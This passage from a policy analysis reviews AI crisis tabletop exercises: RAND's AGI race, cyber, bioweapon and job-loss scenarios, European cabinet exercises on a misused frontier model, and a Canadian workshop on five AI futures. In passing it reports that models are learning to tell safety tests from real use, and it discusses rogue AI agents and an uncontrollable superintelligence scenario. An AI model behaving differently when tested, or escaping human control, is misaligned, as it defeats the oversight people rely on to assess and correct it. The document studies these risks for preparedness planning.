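The advice also depended on how much time players thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Even players who accepted everything in the briefing could disagree about the timing. A player who defined AGI as AI that can do human-level work might expect its effects to arrive over years, as employers and armed forces learned to use it, while one who defined it as AI that rapidly improves itself might expect them within weeks.

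Players who expected a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's traditional processes. Ordinary decisions pass through agency lawyers and budget offices, and new money usually needs a vote in Congress. If the government has only a few months in which to act usefully, a response that follows these steps may come too late to have any effect.

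But the normal route also gives people a chance to discover that the claim is wrong. Officials are least likely to check when a company announces AGI and asks for urgent help. The players who are surest that AGI has arrived will want the shortcut most, and they may also see the least need for a check. A procedure agreed in advance could reduce this conflict between speed and checking, for example by releasing support in stages as tests confirm what the company says. This would be slower than providing all the support at once, but much faster than an ordinary appropriation.

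#### What to give the company

Players often favoured support through capital investment and looser energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

These forms of help work at very different speeds. Relaxing energy rules doesn't produce electricity until somebody builds a power plant or a transmission line, which normally takes years, so it would do little for a race that ends in 12 months. Capital may not be the main constraint, given what the largest American companies already spend. Data could reach a company much sooner, but it carries the most obvious security risk. Mahmood's testimony describes an escalating Chinese campaign to steal American AI, and a model trained on classified material would be an even better target than an ordinary one because stealing it could also expose government secrets.

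For the longer term, players wanted a framework for relations between the government and the companies developing advanced AI that would create opportunities to collaborate as the technology became more powerful. In turn 2, the government has to negotiate with a company that already has what the government wants. An earlier agreement could settle what the company must show officials and what the public gets in return for its money. It could also cover what happens if the government concludes that the system is dangerous and wants the company to stop.

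### Cyber Surprise: a rival with a better cyber AI

RAND has run Cyber Surprise six times. In the scenario, China has deployed an AI system for cyber operations that outclasses what the United States has. In October 2025, Girven named it among the scenarios whose reports were to follow. Players in the rogue-AI runs spent turn 1 arguing about who was responsible, whereas players in Cyber Surprise are told that the rival is China and must decide what to do, with dilemmas about disclosure, disruption and allies.

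Private companies own most of the networks that need protection, and officials can't defend a hospital group or an electricity company without telling it something. But a warning that reaches thousands of companies will also reach the Chinese government, which would learn what US officials know and might work out how they know it. Chinese operators could then change their methods, or rush to use access they expected to lose. Staying silent would protect the source of the intelligence but leave the companies exposed.

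The US government already makes a smaller version of this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for their own operations. Officials can debate flaws one at a time when people find them, but an AI system that found thousands quickly would leave no time for that. A government would then need a general rule, probably one that leans towards repair. Officials could also urge companies to fix a flaw without explaining how they learned of it, although an observant opponent would learn something from an unusual burst of urgent repairs.

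The second possibility is to disrupt the Chinese system before it does more harm, for instance by sabotaging the computers it runs on. An early operation is the most likely to work but the hardest to justify, because China may so far have used the system only to spy, which states generally tolerate. The United States would also be attacking in the one area where its opponent is stronger. A failed operation would reveal American methods and give China a grievance, and even a successful one might destroy only one copy of the software. If Chinese commanders thought the intrusion was aimed at their military communications, they might take it as the start of a much larger operation.

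Allies add to both problems. American and allied networks are connected, so a weakness in one country can become a way into another, and an allied government that hasn't been told can't fix it. But telling more governments the secret makes a leak more likely, and some allies would have more to lose from a quarrel with China. Washington would also have to decide whether to share its best defensive AI. Keeping those systems at home would make its technical secrets easier to protect but leave its allies easier targets.

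The real situation is now closer to the scenario than it was when RAND designed it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI models with remarkable cyber abilities have already emerged. According to most assessments, China either has such models already or will have them in slightly less than a year. That would make China roughly equal, whereas the scenario assumes it is superior. A government has to decide whom to warn and how quickly to repair networks even if its rival is only equally good. But sabotage looks much less reckless between equals than it does for the weaker side. Repeating the exercise with the same briefing but an equal Chinese system would show how much of the players' advice depended on the system being described as superior.

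### Viral Uplift: a virus made with AI

Each run of Viral Uplift had about 12 players, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire biological weapons made in a similar way.

The players therefore face two emergencies that need different responses. The pandemic is a public health crisis with no enemy, at least at the start, because nobody released the virus on purpose. In the race for weapons, which is a security crisis, the people who pose the threat have not yet acted. Threatening retaliation may influence a government that is considering a weapon, but it can't prevent a laboratory accident.

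Shenk and colleagues found that the players' advice consistently depended on a few disputed judgments. One was whether AI is a force multiplier for biological threats or a game changer. If it is a force multiplier, it makes people who are already dangerous faster or more effective, so the number of possible attackers stays fairly small and security services may already know many of them. If it is a game changer, it alters the kind of threat, for example by putting biological weapons within reach of people who could never have made them before, and almost anybody with access to the right model could be a suspect.

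That judgment affects another dispute, over whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular actors. Restrictions appeal most to people who think AI is a game changer, and they work even on actors no intelligence agency has heard of. But they also affect everyone else, including researchers with legitimate uses for the same abilities, and they are hard to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters and the developer can't recall them. Pursuing actors leaves legitimate users alone, but the government has to find the right people in time. That is easier with a state laboratory that employs hundreds than with a small group that has never attracted attention.

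The two options can be combined. According to a short summary on the website ThinkTankWeekly, the report by Shenk and colleagues emphasises doing so, while recognising that both would be hard to govern. The summary also says the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible. If so, restrictions would only delay dangerous actors from getting the capability. That delay can still be very useful if a government uses the extra months to work on defences.

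Players also disagreed about thresholds for deterrence and escalation. A government has to decide which acts would justify force, and the scenario includes several possibilities, from trying to acquire a weapon to releasing one. If Washington sets the threshold at an attack, it accepts that rivals will build up their stocks. If it sets the threshold at acquisition, it may have to act on uncertain intelligence against a laboratory that also makes vaccines. The accidental pandemic makes the decision harder, because a state that suffers a second outbreak might not believe it was also an accident.

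The last disputed judgment RAND names concerns the tension between security and scientific and commercial progress, which is particularly awkward here. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, players wanted to build resilience through more medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments. Researchers might develop those faster with the same kind of AI that the restrictions would cover. A rule that kept a dangerous group from using a model for a year but also delayed a vaccine by several months could easily cause more deaths than it prevented once a pandemic had begun, though it might be worthwhile before then.

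#### Why players put surveillance first

The players named better biological surveillance (watching for signs of disease in a population) and early warning as the highest-priority capability. They also asked for monitoring and analysis of how the weapons capability was spreading, and for more intelligence and counterintelligence.

There is a strong case for ranking surveillance first, because its value doesn't depend on how the disputed questions are answered. An early sign of an outbreak is useful whether AI was a multiplier or a game changer, and whether the source was an attacker, a careless laboratory or nature. Surveillance is a no-regret action even in RAND's stricter sense, since natural epidemics will continue with or without AI. It may have done so well partly because people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree on it.

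But its position is also partly due to the scenario. The players had just watched a virus spread around the world, so they naturally wanted earlier detection. Disease surveillance detects an outbreak only after people have been infected, and it doesn't help find the states and groups that are trying to build weapons in the other half of the scenario. If RAND had given the same players only the race for weapons, they might well have put intelligence on laboratories first. The combined scenario gives good evidence that officials think disease surveillance is inadequate, but weaker evidence that it should be funded ahead of measures that work earlier.

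### Mass job loss and the speed of government

The Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society games took place between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. In their report on the games, Shenk, Girven, Smith and Sytsma conclude that economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly and that existing safety nets might be overwhelmed. The warning is as much about speed as the number of jobs. Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, on the assumption that people who lose a job will find a similar one. That assumption fails if the whole occupation is disappearing. A laid-off accountant can't move to another firm if all the firms have laid off their accountants, and retraining takes longer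 than the benefits last.

#### The money behind the safety net

The government might also have less to spend just as more people needed help. Taxes on labour provide two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a RAND brief published two days after the report on the games. If those receipts fell by 10 percent, total federal revenue would fall by almost 7 percent, and any additional benefits would add to the shortfall. Those receipts could fall by a larger percentage than employment, because income tax takes a higher share of high salaries and AI may replace well-paid office workers first.

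How bad this gets depends on assumptions about the economy that a two-hour game can't test. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute at the AI company Anthropic, models three possible paths to 2030.

| | Modest change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth by 2030 | Less than half a percentage point higher | 15 percent a year |
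| Unemployment | A tenth of a percentage point higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers |
| Labour's share of income | | Falls from 60 to 45 percent |

In the middle path, labeled "substantial", GDP rises by 8 percent and cognitive employment falls by 4 percent by 2030. The median answers in a survey of US adults that accompanied the model were consistent with this path, although views varied widely.

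On the modest path, existing benefits would cope with little noticeable strain, so the players' warning applies to something closer to the extreme path. If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, the economy has to grow by a third for total wages to stay the same, which takes slightly more than two years at 15 percent a year. The fiscal problem on this path may be who receives the income, since the country would have plenty of it. More would go to the owners of capital, whom the federal tax system relies on much less than it relies on workers, and many former employees would have no wage at all.

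The danger then comes at the beginning, when jobs have gone and growth has not yet made up for the losses. Korinek and colleagues spread their extreme change over about four years. RAND usually sets its exercises only 12 to 18 months ahead, and if the economic games did the same, players had to imagine the disruption arriving much sooner. A legislature might be able to redesign its taxes in four years but not in one. The conclusion that disruption could outpace every government tool is therefore more convincing for the shorter period, and people who expect slower change don't have to accept it.

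#### Keeping the public's consent

The economic games covered more than jobs and taxes. Sytsma and colleagues describe what participants thought a country would need to get through a period in which "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". Legitimacy here means that people accept the right of institutions to make decisions. The report also mentions that AGI could concentrate power.

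These problems can reinforce one another. If income moves from millions of employees to a few companies, the government becomes more dependent on those companies for revenue and possibly for technical help. Voters may then doubt that officials negotiating with the companies are acting for the public. An unpopular government will find it harder to pass the taxes that would pay for support, and failing to provide that support will make it less popular still. An official who has to shut down a malfunctioning system that much of the economy uses will also need the public to put up with the consequences.

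Better crisis management helps much more with RAND's security scenarios than with mass job loss. A small committee can decide to isolate a data centre or send a message to Beijing, but it can't make people regard a new distribution of income as fair.

#### Players from outside government

In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), players act as leaders of businesses and civil society organisations rather than officials advising the President, according to a description on the discussion website Society Speaks. This changes which responses are sensible. A company can delay layoffs, retrain staff or share profits with them. A union can bargain, and a charity can help people whom official programmes miss. None of them can raise taxes or change how long unemployment benefits last.

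They also face competitive pressure, which a committee advising the President does not. An employer who keeps workers when competitors have replaced theirs with cheaper AI may lose customers and eventually have to dismiss everyone. Each company might prefer that all of them move more slowly but still have good reasons to move quickly itself. Players in business roles can therefore sincerely want government action to slow all companies down, even if they would not slow down alone. For the same reason, a player's promise in such a game is weak evidence of what a real chief executive would do under pressure from shareholders.

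For comparison, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, held a workshop in Washington in July 2026 with the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the wealth that AI creates. The 46 participants were leaders from leading AI developers, organised labour, civil society and international organisations. They mapped two very different futures and worked backwards to identify steps worth taking in 2026 in either case.

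Participants favoured using taxation and government purchasing to share AI's wealth and to bring in policies that benefit workers. They also favoured wider access to open-source AI models trained on local data. They disagreed sharply about financing, about how likely each future was and about whether their ambitions matched the scale of the change. Both organisers care about shared prosperity, so a group they invited was likely to favour sharing wealth. The disagreement about financing is more informative. Even a sympathetic group with two days to talk agreed more easily on where the money should go than on where it should come from, so a two-hour RAND game would probably not get much further.

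### What recurs across the scenarios

Players made related requests in three very different scenarios, Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift. The table compares these requests under three headings.

| Request | Two Moonshots | Robot Insurgency | Viral Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical analysis | Checking claims about AGI and its value | Working out what the agents can do and who made them | Tracking and analysing the spread of the capability |
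| Arrangements with companies | A framework for dealing with AI developers | Access to AI experts and to data from network owners | Public-private partnerships |
| Early warning | Knowledge of AI progress at home and abroad | A way to tell whether more attacks are coming | Disease surveillance and better intelligence |

Resilience also recurs, as backup systems in Robot Insurgency and medical countermeasures in Viral Uplift. In the economic games, the worry that safety nets would be overwhelmed is also about resilience, in this case that of households.

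The requests stayed similar even though the players and the crises changed, which is a reason to take these patterns seriously. But the similarity may partly reflect how the exercises were designed and written up. RAND's reports use the same headings of key issues, capabilities and playbooks, and Gregory Smith co-authored all the after-action reports on these scenarios and the economic ones. Analysts who have found a need for rapid AI analysis in one set of notes may recognise it more readily in the next. All the scenarios also begin with AI taking a government by surprise, and almost any group in that position would ask for warning.

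The headings also cover different kinds of work. A team that can test a company's claim to have built AGI may be able to analyse captured AI agents, because both jobs require people who understand advanced models, but disease surveillance requires laboratories, doctors and epidemiologists. If a government reads "early warning" in three reports and sets up one office to do it all, that office will probably be good at only one of the three jobs. Technical analysis of AI models is the best candidate for a single investment that would help in several of these crises. Agreements with AI companies are a close second, since much of the analysis depends on their cooperation.

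Other advice applies only in a particular scenario. Looser energy regulations make sense in a race to build AGI, but they don't help to stop a virus. Targeted shutdown of robots matters only if somebody or something has taken control of them. Policy towards China is the most consequential example. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups came to see China as a vital partner once they knew that the attackers were rogue agents. In Cyber Surprise, China has the superior weapon. In Two Moonshots, players faced with the same Chinese programme disagreed over whether to obstruct it or seek an understanding with Beijing.

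That split is more revealing than the differences between scenarios, which show that players were listening to the briefing. When players give different advice on the same script, the cause must be something they brought with them, such as how they define AGI or how much they fear it. Research might narrow some of these differences before a crisis, for example by studying how long a technical lead in AI tends to last. More intelligence gathering won't settle how much risk to humanity is acceptable in exchange for an advantage over China, because that disagreement is political.

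RAND plans to compare scenarios more systematically. Smith and colleagues expect to look for trends within each scenario once they have run it enough times to judge which policies are best, and possibly for trends across scenarios. Giving the same group two different crises would be especially helpful, because it would separate the effect of the scenario from that of the participants.

Such a comparison should also examine the demand for speed, which recurs in nearly every scenario. In Two Moonshots, players who expected a lasting first-mover advantage supported bypassing normal procedure. In the economic games, the government also looked too slow, but part of the danger was that the public would stop accepting its decisions. If officials skipped the usual checks to give an AI company money and classified data, and that company's products then put large numbers of people out of work, officials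 would struggle to persuade those people to trust the next emergency measure.

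## Exercises with European and Canadian officials

Players in RAND's American exercises act for a country whose companies build many of the strongest AI models, but officials elsewhere often have to plan for models that their governments do not own and cannot inspect. In three European exercises, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France started with a leading model that their own state had funded, an unusual advantage that was worth much less by the second turn. In a broader exercise, Canadian officials spent a day in Ottawa with AI researchers and company staff discussing five futures, which ranged from a near standstill in AI to machines that nobody can control.

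### The FlowGPT crisis

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) and the Canadian research institute Mila jointly developed the European exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each session, for a total of 45 to 60 players. Officials made up a much larger share of the players than in RAND's rogue-AI runs. But civil servants playing ministers can only guess how much political damage a real minister would accept.

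The sessions used RAND's two-turn Day After format, with a scenario based on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI risks backed by more than 30 countries. The organisers knew the assessment well, since Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, chairs it, and Stephen Clare, one of Shamir's co-authors, was a lead writer. According to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*, the assessment describes an AI agent that found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software at a leading competition and placed in the top 5 percent of more than 400 teams. The scenario's writers could therefore use a hacking ability that a real system had already shown.

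In turn 1, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model (one of the most capable available), for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Ministers are embarrassed, but they have some leverage and can press the company to tighten its safeguards or restrict who can use the model.

In turn 2, a competitor's open-weight model appears, with capabilities equivalent to FlowGPT's and few safety constraints. Criminals no longer need FlowGPT, and nobody can recall the new model. The government can therefore no longer influence the attacks through FlowGPT's developer.

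### When a wave of crime becomes a national crisis

Players in all three sessions argued about when the attacks would become a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem. RAND's American groups hardly had to ask this about the rogue-AI attack, because people had already died by the time their first briefing began. The point is less obvious with criminal hacking, since police, companies and cybersecurity agencies deal with it every day and a sharp rise might at first look like a temporary increase.

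Shamir and colleagues found that without clear triggers, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The players wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds in advance. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide what the thresholds would measure.

The number of attacks that involve AI is probably a bad measure, although it is the most obvious one. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which brings governments and companies together on international problems, argues in a white paper that officials can now mostly assume attackers use AI. The more important questions are what effects AI produces and how much capability it adds, which is hard to determine even in hindsight. According to Black Hat MEA, the Safety Report found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored hackers use AI, but could not establish that AI had made attacks larger or more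 severe overall, because causality is hard to prove. If a cabinet waited for proof that FlowGPT had caused the surge, the surge might be over before it acted.

Effects are easier to count. A threshold could depend on how many hospitals have had to turn patients away, for example, or how many essential services have failed at once, and it would work whether or not the attackers used AI. But it would give no warning, because the harm would already have happened. A government could add an earlier threshold, based on what a model can do in tests, to start preparations without declaring a crisis.

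Either threshold would need a steady supply of information. The Paris Peace Forum thinks the most serious gap is in evidence of actual misuse, because most work over the past three years has gone into assessing models before their release. The *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, identifies related problems, including inconsistent definitions of an AI incident, late detection, and response capacity that exists in plans but not in practice. A precise threshold won't help much if agencies count incidents differently or learn of them weeks late.

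According to Shamir and colleagues, national agencies also had no overall picture of which essential services and government networks were most vulnerable to attackers using AI, so they could not decide which systems to help first. RAND's American players had a similar problem when they wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure but had only broad official categories to go by. A review of exposed systems would be fairly cheap compared with most of what players in these exercises ask for, and it would also help against ordinary criminals.

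### Relying on the developer's word

The ministers could not judge FlowGPT's risks for themselves. They had to rely on assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and that might be biased in its favour. The developer had obvious reasons to blame careless users or the victims' poor security, and the government had no good way to tell whether any such blame was fair.

Players responded by asking for independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. That would remove the conflict of interest, but government testers would still find it difficult to measure how models behave. Fattahi's (2026) summary of the Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. A government laboratory could therefore honestly report that a model behaves well when it behaves differently in real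 use.

The laboratory's job is somewhat easier for criminal misuse. Testers can try the tricks criminals use and see whether FlowGPT helps them break into a copy of a real network. But even excellent testers can't tell from the model alone who has been using it, how often, or against whom, because the developer holds those records. So it makes sense that players asked separately for structured flows of information between developers and government, since paying for a laboratory alone would solve only half of the problem.

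Shamir and colleagues point to public funding and government purchasing as leverage to get more information. In the scenario, the state had already funded the developer but still depended on what the company chose to share. The funding would have given the state more influence if the original agreement had required the company to report serious misuse and give government testers access. Adding those terms during a crisis is much harder, because by then ministers need the company's help immediately. EU law also lets the European Commission demand information from developers of the most capable models, but a national cabinet would have to go through the Commission to use that power.

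Some of the missing institutions are now planned. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, reports that Germany's National Security Council has announced an AI Security Institute. His main concern is whether European governments can get access to the best American models for their own use. This access also matters for testing, since an institute that can examine only European models would know little about the models criminals are most likely to prefer.

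### Acting against a national champion

The cabinet would be admitting that its own oversight had failed if it acted against FlowGPT's developer. It would also face political and economic damage from turning on a company it had treated as a strategic asset. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, players considered giving money and sensitive data to a company that claimed to have built AGI. The European scenario begins some time after such a decision, when the company has become difficult to disown.

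State support gives ministers influence over the company, but also a reason not to use that influence. The minister who approved the funding may have to explain why the product is helping criminals empty people's bank accounts. If that minister also decides whether the situation counts as a crisis, the argument about thresholds becomes partly political. Agreeing on a threshold in advance would therefore also make it harder for a government to ignore harm that it finds embarrassing.

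The scenario gives European governments more power over a leading model than most of them have. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe lags on key measures of competitiveness and has limited leverage in the AI value chain (the chips, data centres, models and services that AI depends on). France comes closest to the fictional situation because it has Mistral, a developer that its leaders have openly championed. A Dutch cabinet would more likely be dealing with a foreign company, which it would find easier to criticise but much harder to influence.

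The main findings combine the sessions from all three countries, so they are best read as problems the three governments share. French officials would probably find the national champion the hardest part of the scenario, while Dutch officials would probably worry more about access to information. Running the scenario with FlowGPT owned by an American company would test this directly, because it would remove both the embarrassment and the leverage of having a national champion.

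### After the open-weight rival appears

The second turn changes how the first turn's options look. If the cabinet restricted FlowGPT in turn 1, accepting the damage to its own champion, criminals will switch to the rival model once it is available. Honest customers, including companies that use FlowGPT to find holes in their own security, will still face the restrictions, so defenders could end up worse off than if the cabinet had done nothing.

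Early restrictions can still be worthwhile. If an equivalent open-weight model appears months later, the government may have enough time to repair the most exposed systems. But the cabinet would need some idea of how soon such a model was likely to appear, and it would have to start the repairs on the same day as the restrictions.

Players' proposals for hardening critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Restricting access largely stops working in turn 2, but simulated attacks remain as useful as before, and the government could ask FlowGPT's developer, the national champion, to help run them. This would make the company an asset again, which might also make ministers more willing to be firm with it over misuse.

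Governments can't assume that someone else has already tested the open-weight model. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (August 2026) reported that the White House had left open-weight models out of its voluntary security testing. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, wanted American open models to become a leading choice around the world. The policy may well make countries less dependent on Chinese models, but a European cabinet could face the scenario in turn 2 because of a model that an ally had promoted.

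Because the government has less influence over the source of the attacks, what it tells potential victims matters more. Players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than silence or a general warning. A hospital can act on news that criminals are exploiting a flaw in a particular type of server, but not on a general warning about AI-enabled crime. To target its advice, the government must know which organisations are most exposed, which again requires the missing cyberdefence review.

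### Too slow to negotiate

FlowGPT's users, its victims and the developer of the open-weight rival could be in any country. Players considered international cooperation necessary but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. They wanted multilateral frameworks that governments could activate quickly.

They also debated how widely to share threat intelligence. Governments could limit it to a small group of trusted allies or share it broadly, even with potential adversaries. A small group can act sooner and is less likely to leak. Broad sharing would reach more victims and might make sense against criminals, since a gang with an open-weight model can attack Chinese companies as easily as German ones. The case for broad sharing is much weaker if some of the criminals work for a state that would receive the warnings.

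Crises sometimes make new agreements possible, and players discussed using the simulated crisis to secure attention and money for lasting improvements. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Its examples include nuclear safety norms after Chernobyl, international bank regulation after the 2007–08 financial crisis, and stronger national cyber authorities after the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks.

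The dates make this less reassuring for the ministers in the exercise. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, very fast for a treaty, and agreed on the Basel III banking rules about two years after the worst of the financial crisis. Chatham House's examples support the view that a crisis creates political will to prepare for the next emergency, but they give little reason to expect an agreement in time for the current one unless diplomats have already done most of the drafting.

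Ministries within a single government can also be slow to cooperate, and a cabinet exercise may hide this by bringing them all into one discussion. In a separate exercise on AI-enabled hybrid attacks (which mix cyberattacks with other pressure short of open war), participants joined from Poland or remotely from their home countries. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the teams from NATO countries struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones. An observer said ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other".

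Larger exercises test this kind of coordination better. According to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency brought together more than 5,000 people for two days in June 2026 to respond to simulated attacks on ports and railways. They had to keep essential services running while cargo stood still and trains stopped at borders. An exercise like that can show whether a warning reaches a port operator, but it is less suited to showing whether ministers would act against a company they had funded. A government would learn more by linking it to a cabinet-level exercise, so that the real agencies had to act on the cabinet's decisions.

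### The Ottawa workshop

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held their scenario workshop on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota of CIGI wrote the event's report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, which begins with five paths that AI capabilities might take.

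| Trajectory | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Stall | Barely more capable than today |
| Plateau | Better than people at many tasks, but stuck on some key abilities |
| Fast | Much more capable, and on course to surpass people at all intellectual work in the following years or decades |
| Accelerating | AGI, possibly because AI has automated much of AI research |
| Exponential | Superintelligence, which vastly exceeds human ability at most or all intellectual work |

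Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined these paths with two other uncertainties: whether people could reliably control AI, and whether the leading systems would belong to many actors, two, or one. They chose five scenarios from the 30 possible combinations.

| Scenario | Who has the leading AI | Under human control? | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Many companies and countries | Yes | Misuse and disruption as adoption spreads |
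| Precarious Precipice | Many companies and countries | Mostly | Job losses, over-reliance and a sudden jump to AGI |
| Hypercompetition | At least two companies or states with superintelligence | Yes | War |
| Hyperpower | One company or state with superintelligence | Yes | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody: the superintelligence (ASI) acts for itself | No | Human extinction |

The five scenarios lean towards extreme cases because the organisers considered these the most challenging and the most neglected. Three involve superintelligence. Two of those assume that people can control it, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota think highly unlikely within a few years. They included these two scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that outcome.

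They left out the accelerating path on the grounds that AGI would soon give way to superintelligence, since the owner of one AI that matched a human expert could run many fast copies of it. This is a big assumption. If shortages of chips or slow experiments kept AI near human level for even two or three years, governments would spend those years in a situation that the workshop skipped but that is central to RAND's exercises.

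The slower scenarios have also become outdated quickly. Precarious Precipice is set in 2030 and has AI agents completing technical tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so officials using the scenario now should treat parts of it as a description of the present.

### What the Ottawa groups discussed

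Participants who discussed AI Stall concluded that adoption would transform national security even without better models. They worried that many organisations would depend on the same few AI systems, so that one failure could spread everywhere. They also thought institutional inertia might make security services react too slowly.

In Precarious Precipice, AGI always seemed one innovation away. Participants feared that people would forget how to do work they had handed to machines, which would leave infrastructure and supply chains without a fallback. They suggested licensing AI developers and reporting incidents as aviation does.

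Participants divided Hypercompetition into two cases. If private companies owned the superintelligent systems, participants expected governments to attempt nationalisation and recommended agreeing in advance on how that would work. If two rival states owned the systems, the discussion resembled those of the Cold War. A mistaken belief about who was ahead could itself provoke an attack, so participants wanted channels for rivals to share information.

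In the version of Hyperpower where the United States had sole control, participants considered nuclear confrontation the main risk, because an adversary might strike before the gap grew too wide. They also discussed benefits, although some doubted that superintelligence would fix problems that persist for lack of political will. In the version where China had control, participants identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen".

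These reactions reflect Canada's alliances at least as much as they reflect views about AI. Several participants relied on the United States being an ally with similar values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some thought it was pragmatic to hope that Canada would be on good terms with Washington when the moment came. This was a strange basis for national security planning in March 2025, when the US President was openly talking about making Canada the 51st state. A scenario in which Canada had to deal with an unfriendly American superpower would have been more uncomfortable but probably more useful.

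The Rogue ASI discussion resembled RAND's rogue-AI runs. Participants in both considered electromagnetic pulse weapons and wanted to learn the rogue system's goals. The Ottawa participants discussed the consequences in more depth, acknowledging that a global pulse could cause mass starvation and the collapse of society. They put the most emphasis on preventing such an AI through international agreements. The workshop's scenario material probably encouraged this, since its premise is that a superintelligence would most likely be impossible to stop once it could outthink humanity. RAND's players faced agents that were already loose, so prevention was no longer an option.

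### Which policies held up across the futures

The report's appendix lists 45 recommendations from seven scenario discussions in Ottawa, followed by nine priorities from the closing session. Archives that would survive a digital disaster appear in three of the seven discussions and again among the closing priorities. Ways of verifying international agreements also appear in three discussions, but not among the closing priorities. International cooperation in some form appears in six of the discussions.

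That last count is less significant than it looks because it combines different kinds of cooperation. In AI Stall, cooperation meant sharing safety information, mainly with allies. In the contest between two states, it meant talking to the rival, and in the Chinese version of Hyperpower, it meant building a coalition against a rival. A government can't prepare for all of these scenarios just by deciding to cooperate more.

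Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves sorted the possible policies into "no regrets" actions, which are likely to be useful in several or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter most in one scenario. Their 11 no-regrets actions overlap considerably with the European players' priorities.

| Need | Canadian no-regrets list | European players' priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefence | Harden digital systems | Review the exposure of critical systems |
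| Response to incidents | Monitoring and coordinated emergency protocols | Thresholds agreed in advance |
| Information about AI | Transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers | Regular information from developers |
| International cooperation | Shared understanding of risks, including with rivals | Frameworks that governments can activate quickly |
| Displaced workers | Retraining and income support | None |

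The agreement in the first four rows is somewhat informative, because one list comes from a story about criminals and the other from five very different futures. The two projects are less independent on international cooperation, since Clare had written a proposal for an international convention on AI with Cass-Beggs in 2024, before either event.

Stronger cyberdefence best fits the no-regrets label, as it did in RAND's rogue-AI runs, and it would be worthwhile even if AI stalled. One Ottawa participant compared preparation for superintelligence to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams and deliveries. The comparison suits cyberdefence and the detection of new diseases very well, but it is much less apt for another item on the list, the widespread adoption of reliable AI tools. In Precarious Precipice, adopting AI too widely is one of the main dangers, and officials may not know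 which tools are reliable until many organisations depend on them.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to implement both kinds of policy as soon as possible, because the stakes are so high and the costs relatively modest. But some of the necessary bets conflict with each other. The bet for AI Stall is to promote rapid adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while Precarious Precipice may call for international limits on adoption. A government can prepare both policies by drafting laws and training staff, but it can't carry out both at once. A moratorium on superintelligence would also be very expensive if the technology turned out to be safe.

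Other groups have drawn up quite different lists of robust policies, partly because they are trying to protect different things. *AI preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, recommends a unified European capital market, special zones for computing infrastructure, and government salaries for AI experts close to what industry pays. Much of this concerns Europe's ability to compete, which CFG regards as a foundation in any future. The salaries would also help staff the independent testing that the European players wanted.

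### One crisis compared with a range of futures

The European exercises were much better at showing how problems make each other worse. Ministers hesitated to act against a company they had backed, and they relied on it to tell them how serious the situation was. A workshop participant can recommend both national champions and strong oversight without noticing the conflict. The Ottawa group that discussed private superintelligence recommended regulation, antitrust measures and agreements on nationalisation, but nobody had to apply them to a company whose success they had promised voters.

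An exercise built around a single crisis also hides the risks its scenario omits. Disinformation was not among the main issues from the FlowGPT sessions, but it appears in all three futures in *From foresight to execution*, a study by the Dutch think tank Clingendael. In these futures, hostile actors use AI to destabilise Europe's information environment. The study rates the risks from uncontrolled open-source models as medium and describes more severe damage in a future where foreign powers treat Europe as a digital colony. An official who had played only the FlowGPT scenario would probably rank those two dangers in the opposite order.

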